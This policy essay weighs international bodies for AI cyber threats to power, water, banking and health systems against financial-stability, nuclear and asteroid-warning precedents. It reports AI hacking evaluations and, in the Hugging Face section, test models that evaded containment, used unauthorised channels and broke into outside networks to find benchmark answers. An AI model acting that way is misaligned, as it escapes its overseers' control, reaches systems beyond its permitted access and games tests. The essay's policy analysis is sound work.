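# International Institutions for AI Threats to Critical Infrastructure, with Lessons from Asteroid Monitoring and Nuclear Control

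## How AI could damage power, water, banking and health systems

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would endanger a population, such as power, water, banking, health care and communications. Computers now run most of it, and their software contains flaws that intruders can exploit. Finding the serious flaws used to take rare human skill. During 2026, AI models became good enough to do much of this work with little help, whether the person directing them wants to repair a hospital's systems or break them.

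Several governments and scientists have proposed an international body to monitor the danger. Canada wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Global News (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, did not directly answer when journalists asked him on 3 December whether the board would be created. The designers of such a body can draw on two older attempts to manage very large dangers across borders. Astronomers and space agencies watch for asteroids that might strike the Earth, and since 1945 states have tried to control nuclear weapons and the material used to make them. Whether either approach suits AI depends on how the damage would happen, what AI models can do now, and who would be behind an attack.

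### From a software flaw to an outage

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow, such as read private records or change a machine's settings. Once the software's maker knows about the flaw, it can write a correction, called a patch, which every owner must then install. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about.

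In many break-ins, intruders only copy data, which is harmful but does not interrupt service. To cause an outage, an intruder has to reach a computer that people depend on. In a bank or a hospital, that may be an ordinary office system. If staff cannot open the records, they cannot make a payment or check what medicine a patient takes. In a power station or a waterworks, it is more likely to be operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, pumps and circuit breakers. An intruder who can send commands to these computers can make the equipment do the wrong thing.

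A series of attacks on European supermarkets in the autumn of 2026 followed this whole chain, though they put food at risk rather than lives. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets* describes a shop's refrigeration as a system of temperature sensors, controllers, compressors, defrosting mechanisms and alarms, which technicians can adjust remotely. An intruder who gets into a controller can raise the temperature and delay detection by changing the alarm settings. Attackers first struck hundreds of shops in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, then struck again in November in a wider group of countries. One Swedish supermarket said someone had set its fridges and freezers to 50 degrees Celsius, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), and the spoiled food weighed tons and cost millions.

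The attackers do not seem to have needed much skill. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the French fridges were connected directly to the internet and had default passwords. Danfoss, a Danish maker of the controllers, said that most of the affected systems were old products that no longer received security updates. Paul Chichester, another NCSC official, said that this was not an AI attack. The episode is still relevant to the AI threat because it shows that intruders who know where to look can already reach equipment that people rely on.

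Defenders cause some outages themselves, because an owner who learns of a serious flaw may switch the system off until it is patched. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that governments in Europe took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language on which many websites run. In CityNews' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that governments have to apply patches much faster than in the past and often have to suspend services to do so. Disconnecting first and repairing later is sensible for a permit office, which can close its website for three days, but it may do as much harm as an attack at a water company or an intensive care unit, which cannot shut down for that long.

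### Why the same skill repairs and attacks

Frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, are dual use, meaning they can serve both protective or civilian ends and harmful ones. In April, New Zealand's NCSC told network defenders in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) that these models can discover software vulnerabilities, which malicious actors can then exploit at greater speed and scale, and that defenders should look for ways to use AI too.

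Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April and released only to a limited group of firms, brought the matter to wide attention. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, an essay on how American policy should react, Dean stresses that the vulnerabilities Mythos found already existed, and that some of America's adversaries may have known of them and used them quietly. Finding such vulnerabilities once required an elite specialist who worked for a large technology firm or an intelligence agency, or sold on a black market, but the work has become largely automatic.

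Defenders and attackers both find flaws by examining the software, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. The next step is also largely the same, since a maker wants proof that a flaw is real before it spends money on a repair, and a convincing proof is already much of what an attacker needs. After that, the attacker has less to do, because one unpatched machine is enough. The defender needs the maker to write a patch and every owner to install it, and there may be no patch for a discontinued product.

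Dean argues that giving such models to more software companies would on balance make the world safer, because companies that maintain software have a strong incentive to find and fix its flaws. This argument is persuasive for software that somebody still maintains. It is much weaker for old controllers in a pumping station or a cold store, where making flaws easier to find mostly reveals more flaws that nobody will fix.

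He adds that governments, like criminals, sometimes want flaws to stay open, and keep them secret to use for espionage or attack. Unlike criminals, governments have legitimate standing, so the members of an international warning network would include some of the parties with most to gain from withholding a warning.

### What the tests of 2026 measured

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, run by its developer or an outside body. Since 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested how well frontier models can attack computer systems. In its "capture the flag" exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos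 Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each of these exercises tests one skill, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all of them. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

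With only ten attempts each, a difference as large as that between 3 and 6 successes would turn up by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The institute's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, gives better evidence of progress. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the institute was cautious about interpreting this failure because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise, which revealed little about its ability to attack industrial controls. In May the newer version became the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

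The institute says its simulations are easier to attack than real networks. The simulated networks are small, and the model starts with access to them and explicit instructions to attack. No staff watch for intruders, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. From the April results, the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. If the supermarket controllers are typical of how well operators protect old equipment, a good deal of critical infrastructure is in the weakly defended group.

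Other features of the tests lead them to underestimate what an attacker could do. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Performance was still rising at that limit, which an attacker with more money could exceed.

To follow the trend, the institute also sorts separate, narrower tasks by how long they would take a human expert. It estimated, for example, that Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of task AI models could do at that reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated the doubling time at eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded even the faster trend. The figures for the longest tasks are uncertain, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or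 more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they cannot show the limit of its ability. But doubling every 4.7 months means a nearly sixfold increase in a year, so an international committee that met annually would face a quite different threat at each meeting.

In September, OpenAI gave a partial answer to the question about well-defended systems that the institute had left open in April. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its own Preparedness Framework, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them against many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, so it is a different kind of evidence from an outside body's count of attempts. A company has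 little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to add safeguards, although a reputation for powerful models can also help it sell them.

Two days later OpenAI released the model with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that these protections may mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when the work is unrelated to security. Dual use makes such errors hard to avoid. When someone probes a program for weaknesses, a filter often cannot determine from the probing alone whether that person owns the program.

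### Accidents, crimes and attacks by states

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the tests. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only within the company. It also describes how the models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure to get out.

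According to Fortune (2026), the models were only searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. OpenAI's technical report was more critical of the company than of the models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

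All this supports the view that the incident was a failure of engineering and supervision, without hostile intent. If so, familiar remedies apply: stronger isolation for models under test, alarms that staff respond to, and a duty to report small escapes before a large one occurs. However, the isolation failed because the models were skilled at defeating it, so the engineering has to improve as fast as they do. The agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find the answers there. If they had expected to find them on a hospital's servers, the same behaviour could have led them into the hospital's systems.

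Criminals are a separate problem, and their attacks seem to have increased sharply in October. Reuters surveyed 16 firms that respond to cyberattacks, supply security technology or insure against losses, and most reported a sharp rise in breaches that month, in many cases of between 30 and 100 per cent. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. Experts blamed freely available tools that let a model carry out long operations almost unaided. Some firms in the survey gave contrary evidence. According to UA.News' *Cybersecurity firms report surge in incidents in October 2026* (2026), Rapid7 counted 41 per cent more incidents than a year earlier but no more severe ones, and Sophos and Huntress saw no increase. Calls to response firms are also an indirect measure of attacks, since they rise with alarm as well.

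Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but they exploited weaknesses that were not new, and the AI tools gave the attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. If so, much of the defence against AI-assisted crime consists of overdue repairs, and an international body could do a lot of good by getting known patches installed, even before it detects any new kind of attack.

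States also attack infrastructure, with or without AI. Horne said in June that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents in the year to May that affected Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations around it. He said states were probably behind about three-quarters of them (The Record, *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure*, 2026).

The distinction matters to a designer because the responsible party stands in a different relation to the institution each time.

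| Threat | Position of the responsible party | What an institution would need |
|---|---|---|
| Accident during testing | The developer is known, holds the records and wants the failure to stop | Standards for isolating models under test; a duty to report escapes and near misses |
| Criminal misuse | The attacker is hidden, and most governments would like to see an arrest | Fast and discreet warnings to those who can repair; police cooperation across borders |
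| State attack | The attacker may deny everything, and may be a member of the institution | Commitments that rivals will accept, and some means of checking them |

The victim of an attack seldom knows at first which row the attack belongs in. On 30 November the Canadian government disclosed that over several weeks it had detected intruders in its networks who appeared to be using AI tools. The foreign ministry had discovered on 25 November that someone had broken into the online system where firms apply for permits to trade in controlled goods, including weapons, and it restored the service on 28 November, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. The breach affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents. The Defence Department also had to take down a recruitment website temporarily. A portal that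 lists who is buying and selling military goods would interest both a foreign intelligence service and a blackmailer. When it disclosed the attack, the government did not identify the intruders or link the attack to those on the British government and the European Commission that came to light in the same month, as ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) noted.

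An earlier Canadian case is even less clear. In early October, the AI research firm Transluce warned Canada of an apparent attempt by an AI system to break into Library and Archives Canada. It could have been a stray test, a crime or reconnaissance by a state. BetaKit also lists the Australian government and the US Department of Agriculture among the year's targets.

A body that had to establish who was responsible before it acted would have been no use to Canada in that last week of November. Warning and repair can go ahead before the intruder is identified, because the patch is the same whoever it is, but arrests, sanctions and complaints against a member have to wait until responsibility is established.

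### Whether AI has yet caused an outage

As of early December 2026, the closest case to an AI-caused outage of critical infrastructure is a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. On the evening of 26 November, officials took the portals for the state pension and two large benefits offline as a precaution, and they stayed down for more than 48 hours. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham inferred the use of AI from the speed and nature of the intruders' activity. The government has not named the tools or methods, and IBTimes UK cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. Pensions and benefits still reached people's accounts during the outage, and 600 extra staff answered the telephones.

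The welfare payments continued. If they had stopped, millions of people would have been short of money for food and heating, and the welfare system would clearly have met the definition of critical infrastructure. The attack on the European Commission, which the Commission detected on 22 October and also described as AI-assisted, caused a long interruption to office work but not to a service whose failure would endanger people. The Commission shut down several applications and had restored most of them by 19 November. In their public accounts of the attacks they attributed to AI tools that autumn, Britain, Canada and the Commission did not report any loss of power, water, bank payments or hospital care.

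The supermarket attackers did cause physical damage, apparently without AI. Thieves took US$6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, but The Business Times, which mentions the theft among that month's events, does not say that AI played a part, and the theft was not an outage. The record therefore includes AI-assisted intrusions and damage to equipment through operational technology, but no confirmed case of an AI-assisted intrusion causing such damage. Smaller cases may have escaped notice. The NCSC says that some of the AI-assisted attacks since September caused downtime in organisations across several sectors, but public reports of its statement do not name the victims.

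In its annual report of 3 November, the agency judged it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays, against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The forecast covers attempted attacks, and how many of them cause outages will depend a good deal on the old and neglected equipment that Horne complained of at the report's launch, where he spoke of "end-of-life systems kept running for just one more year".

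## Choosing what the body should do and which model to copy

A waterworks with twenty-year-old pump controllers may want an international body to tell it quickly which flaw to close, while a government that distrusts a rival's next AI model may want proof that the rival is keeping its promises. Much of the public debate in 2026 has been about which existing organisation to copy rather than which of these needs the body should serve. Canada's ministers favour the Financial Stability Board, and the leaders of Finland and Norway favour the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

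It is easier to choose a model after deciding what the body should do. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes this case from experience. According to the article, governments facing a crisis concentrated on the problem and on what a new body needed to do, and did not wait for the perfect institutional fit. Its examples include the International Energy Agency, which governments created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which they set up in 1989 to combat money laundering.

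### Five jobs and what each asks of members

Later proposals often start from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), in which Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues listed the functions an international effort might perform and grouped them into four hypothetical institutions. A commission would establish what experts agree on, a governance organisation would set standards and might check compliance, a "collaborative" would spread access to the technology, and a joint project would do safety research.

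Later that year, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the literature in *International AI Institutions* (2023) and identified seven models. One of their additions, stabilisation and emergency response, is important for power grids and hospitals because an institution that only studies and regulates cannot help during an attack. The escapes and break-ins of 2026 have since made it urgent for the institution to keep a register of incidents as well, so that it can warn laboratories about one another's failures.

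Leaving aside spreading access and joint research, five jobs remain for a body concerned with infrastructure. They are listed roughly by how demanding they are.

| Job | What a member has to give | Who does it in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Experts' time, and tolerance for unwelcome findings | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Monitor and warn | Current information on threats, some of it secret or embarrassing | International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) |
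| Register incidents | A duty on its companies and agencies to report their failures | NASA, for American pilots |
| Set standards | Changes to its own laws and rules | Financial Stability Board |
| Verify compliance | Access for outsiders to sites, records or machines | IAEA |

Assessment is easy to organize because scientists can work from published evidence and no government has to act on what they find, but it is slow. The UN's scientific panel on AI released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, two months before OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the first Critical rating for cybersecurity. A body that warns people has to work from unpublished information, so its members must be willing to share what their own agencies and companies have just discovered, including flaws they would rather keep for themselves.

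A register requires more of companies than of governments. Other developers could have learned from the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, but a company that reports a small escape risks lawsuits, regulatory action and bad publicity. Companies would report less to a body that could also punish them. American aviation dealt with the same problem in the 1970s by separating the register from the regulator. Pilots send reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly.

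Standards cost money and cause domestic disputes, since a government must impose them on its own firms while foreign competitors may not face them. Verification is the most intrusive job, because outsiders would need to see information that companies consider trade secrets and states consider military secrets.

The later jobs depend on the earlier ones, though the order is not strict. Inspectors need a standard to inspect against, and the people who write the standard need to know how models have escaped or caused damage. A body that started with verification in 2027 would have to write the standard and learn about those incidents while it was already inspecting.

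### What governments and scientists have proposed

Carney said in mid-September that an AI body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Solomon discussed AI safety with G20 ministers on 18 September, and on 22 September he raised the "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. He said it would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, a longer version of the same news agency story, adds that the tests would check whether models are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do. It also reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would work with Canada and others on evaluation, early warnings and AI security.

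Canada's role has been less clear. When reporters asked Solomon whether the country was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. By 3 December, days after the government disclosed the attack on its export permit system, he was saying Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly", Global News reported. On the same day he announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study cyber defence. In these reports he did not say who would join the board, who would pay for it or what would happen to a model that failed its tests.

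The Finnish and Norwegian leaders' proposal is more ambitious but more tentative. Their declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

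The signatories at launch were 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish original of the launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Many reports described them as 22 countries, but two of the names on the list are Finnish and one is von der Leyen's. A day later the total had reached 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at launch, and the leaders did not specify any thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

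The declaration does not mention the atomic agency. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the comparison himself, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called an IAEA-like body within the UN "our personal preference" but wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject the idea merely because the UN was involved, according to the Romanian outlet DCNews, citing Politico. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the matter, since he finds both more focused than the UN. The two sponsors therefore have a model for what the institution would do but have not decided where it would belong.

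In October, several hundred scientists (press counts range from 350 to 406) signed a letter that is narrower than either proposal. It asks for a registry of incidents and standards for containment, meaning the isolation of models under test. Both measures are very well suited to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but they would do much less against a criminal who rents machines to run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

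The UN scientific panel is the only one of these bodies already operating. All 193 member states established it by resolution, and it has 40 researchers from different disciplines and regions (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). Bengio and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel gathers evidence, and a separate annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is supposed to turn that evidence into policy. The panel cannot require companies to provide data or issue binding warnings. One of its papers stresses the value of testing models in local languages. Models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, a panel member told the summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown in November. Whoever designs warnings could also account for local languages, because many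 people who run waterworks do not work in English.

On 9 November France produced another text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), after a video meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attended. According to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the signatories committed to independent evaluation of advanced models, common criteria for reporting incidents, and early warnings and information sharing about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers are to disclose known risks and build ways to shut models down. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed. Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron claimed the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11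 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

The Paris Call comes closest to meeting a grid operator's needs because it explicitly covers warnings about cyberattacks. But it is a set of promises and has no staff to pass warnings on.

The Bridgetown summit ended on 23 November with an appeal from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who said that governments are too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He asked states to develop a risk management framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that he wants compatible national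 approaches rather than a single set of world rules, and that the closing declaration is a political appeal without firm funding. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, raised the question of liability, which the larger countries had not addressed. She thought an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and she also wanted buyers to have the right to switch off what they have bought.

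In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight and is funded by fees from the firms it regulates. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and a board with a majority of independent experts would oversee tests for cyber, biological and deception risks. Passing could later become a condition for selling in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

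| Proposal | Main jobs | Powers | Backers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | Evaluate models before release | Not specified | Canada, in talks with G7 countries | Unconfirmed |
| Finland–Norway institution | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Left to negotiation | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | A request to UN members to explore it |
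| Scientists' letter | Containment standards, incident registry | Left to governments | Several hundred scientists | A request |
| UN scientific panel | Assess the science | None over states or firms | All 193 UN members | Working; first assessment in July |
| Paris Call | Evaluation, incident reporting, warnings | Voluntary promises | 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | Signed; no organisation behind it |
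| Bridgetown framework | Compatible testing, standards and incident reporting | Left to negotiation | The UN secretary-general and Barbados | Guterres wants it within a year |
| Hassabis's standards body | Test models before release | Voluntary at first, later a condition of sale in the US | Heads of several AI companies | A proposal |

Nearly all of these plans concentrate on the model and its developer, and they hardly cover the operators of infrastructure. Testing before release may keep a dangerous model off the market, but it does not secure a waterworks whose controllers will stay unpatched for another year.

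### Older versions of the idea

Proposals for a body to monitor dangerous technologies in general predate the current alarm about AI. In 2021 the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, joined other futurists in asking the UN secretary-general to consider an Office on Strategic Threats. Their list of threats included loss of control over future AI, an asteroid collision, nuclear escalation, runaway nanotechnology and the weakening of the Earth's magnetic field. An office with that range might usefully summarise research and press other departments to act, but it could hardly do more, because the people who track asteroids and the people who patch hospital software share no data, methods or equipment.

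Others modeled their proposals on finance. In 2019 Robert Fay, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggested a Digital Stability Board to coordinate rules for online platforms. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, extended the comparison to AI. It proposed a scientific panel like the one on climate, an arrangement between the leading AI powers to prevent an arms race, and a "geotechnology stability board" to keep AI crises from spreading. The board would bring together national regulators and international standard setters and deal directly with technology companies. Bremmer and Suleyman expected crises to happen whatever the rules were, so they wanted the board to contain damage as well as prevent it.

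Canada's plan has nearly the same name, but Solomon has spoken of testing models before release, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman wrote mainly about stability afterwards, when a fault or an attack is already spreading from one country to another. Their version is more relevant to infrastructure. The broad word "technology" in both names also leaves room for new risks. The Financial Stability Board's mandate covers weaknesses in the financial system in general, so it could take up crypto-assets and climate risk later without a new organisation being founded. A technology board could do the same for quantum computing, which may one day break the encryption that banks depend on.

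### How the Financial Stability Board works without a treaty

Carney chaired the original, the Financial Stability Board, from 2011 to 2018. G20 leaders created it at their London summit in April 2009, during a banking crisis, by enlarging a forum that the G7 had started ten years before. They did not sign a treaty, and under the board's charter, members take on no legal obligations and make decisions by consensus.

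The arrangement works because the members already hold legal power at home. They are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from about two dozen countries, including the United States, China and Russia, along with the European Union's institutions and organisations such as the International Monetary Fund. They look for weaknesses that could spread across borders. When they find one, they agree on a remedy or ask a specialised group, such as the Basel Committee, which writes rules for banks, to draft it. G20 leaders usually endorse the result. Each regulator then puts it into force under its own country's law, and the members review one another's progress and publish the findings.

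In November 2011, the Financial Stability Board published a list of 29 banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. National regulators later made such banks hold extra capital, and the board sent no inspectors of its own. It is therefore a poor precedent if Canada wants a body that tests AI models itself. A body that copied the board would leave testing to national AI security institutes, compare their results, agree on what counts as a failure and embarrass members that ignored one.

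The comparison fails because AI bodies often lack the powers that central banks have. A central bank can close a bank, but Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the cooperation of their developers and has no authority to stop a release. Many governments have no equivalent body. The United States has shown that it can act, and TechCentral describes this summer's shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 as proof that Washington can switch off the most powerful models overnight. The European Union has a law that covers frontier models. Most other members of a technology stability board would not yet have powers for it to coordinate, so the board might first have to persuade them to pass the laws.

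Banks also have a strong reason to follow the rules, because other banks will not deal with one that regulators distrust. The Financial Action Task Force, which also has no treaty, uses this pressure deliberately by publishing lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks everywhere then treat payments from those countries with suspicion. Macron seems to have something similar in mind for AI. He told the Bridgetown summit that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX. The European market might be large enough to make that threat work on an American or Chinese company, but Barbados's market is too small, which is one reason a small state gains more from a common list than from its own laws.

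Agreements of this sort hold only as long as members want them to. When the large Swiss bank Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the authorities had a restructuring plan of the kind the board had promoted for years. They set it aside and arranged a takeover by the bank's rival UBS within days. They may have been right, but a foreign regulator who had relied on the plan could do nothing about it. The international minimum tax on companies, which countries agreed through the OECD in 2021, suffered a larger defeat. According to IPS Journal, the effort unravelled when President Donald Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States from the deal. A treaty would not have prevented the withdrawal, but treaties usually make withdrawing slower and more public.

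### Money, staff and time

The three organisations that designers most often have in mind differ enormously in size, largely because of the jobs they do.

| | Financial Stability Board | IAEA | IAWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A charter without legal force; an association under Swiss law since 2013 | A treaty that states ratify | A statement of intent that each participant signs |
| Money | The Bank for International Settlements pays most of the costs | Members' dues: a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year, plus donations | None of its own; participants pay for their own work |
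| Staff | A few dozen, many on loan from members | About 2,500 | None of its own |
| From proposal to first work | About seven months (November 2008 to June 2009), building on an older forum | Three and a half years to its founding (December 1953 to July 1957), and over eight to its first inspection (1962) | A little over five years (2008 to January 2014) |

IAWN costs almost nothing because it uses telescopes that already existed. Astronomers had been pooling observations for decades, and the network gave them an agreed way to communicate jointly with governments. AI security institutes could form a similar network at little cost, and to some extent they have. Finlay calls the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the institutes, one of the most tangible results of the recent AI summits and suggests connecting it to the UN panel. But unlike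 astronomers, who need no permission to observe the sky, the institutes need a developer's consent or a law to examine an unreleased model.

Much of the IAEA's money is spent on work that an AI body might not do, such as technical help with medicine and power stations, but verification still takes more than a third of the agency's regular budget. A government that proposes an "IAEA for AI" without offering money is proposing a much smaller organisation. The UN's experience this autumn is not encouraging. Guterres wants initial pledges of about three billion dollars for a fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung.

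Time may be the worst constraint. If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can do kept doubling every 4.7 months for as long as it took to found the IAEA, it would double about nine times before a new body opened. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but even a much slower trend would outpace a treaty negotiation. The Financial Stability Board started within months because its founders expanded an existing body and did not need parliaments to ratify anything.

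Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 offers a similar opening. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of the presidency and has offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. If he and Carney wanted to repeat what G20 leaders did in London in 2009, they could start with the institutes' network, add the agencies that already warn hospitals and utilities about cyberattacks, and decide on the legal form later.

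### Whether a body is premature, and whether there should be only one

The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank usually sceptical of technology regulation, considers an international body premature. The case for waiting is reasonable. By early December no one had confirmed that an AI-assisted attack had cut off power, water or hospital care, the best tests use networks that are easier to attack than real ones, and governments have not agreed on which capabilities should alarm them. An institution founded now might adopt the wrong measurements and defend them for decades.

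The strength of the objection depends on the job. It is quite convincing against verification, because there is no agreed rule to verify, and inspections without a clear standard tend to cause resentment. It is much weaker against a register of incidents. A register would help show whether the danger is smaller than people fear, and if it is, little would be lost by closing the register. Warnings about flaws are not premature either, since attackers are already using flaws that have been public for years.

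AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects from the opposite side. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws instead, including those against computer intrusion, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. He is right that treaty talks are no excuse for delaying prosecution. But prosecution comes after the damage, and it cannot reach attackers who are unidentified or protected by their own governments. It also provides no way for a laboratory in California to quickly tell a hospital in Nairobi what it has discovered.

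Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment question the idea of a single body. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge of the whole. Events so far match that expectation. The second half of 2026 alone has brought the UN panel's first assessment, a Global Dialogue, a Security Council briefing, the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown appeal, and several governments signed more than one of them. Members of the Security Council worried about intruding on the work of other UN agencies, and a writer in IPS Journal warned that putting everyone in charge leaves no one responsible.

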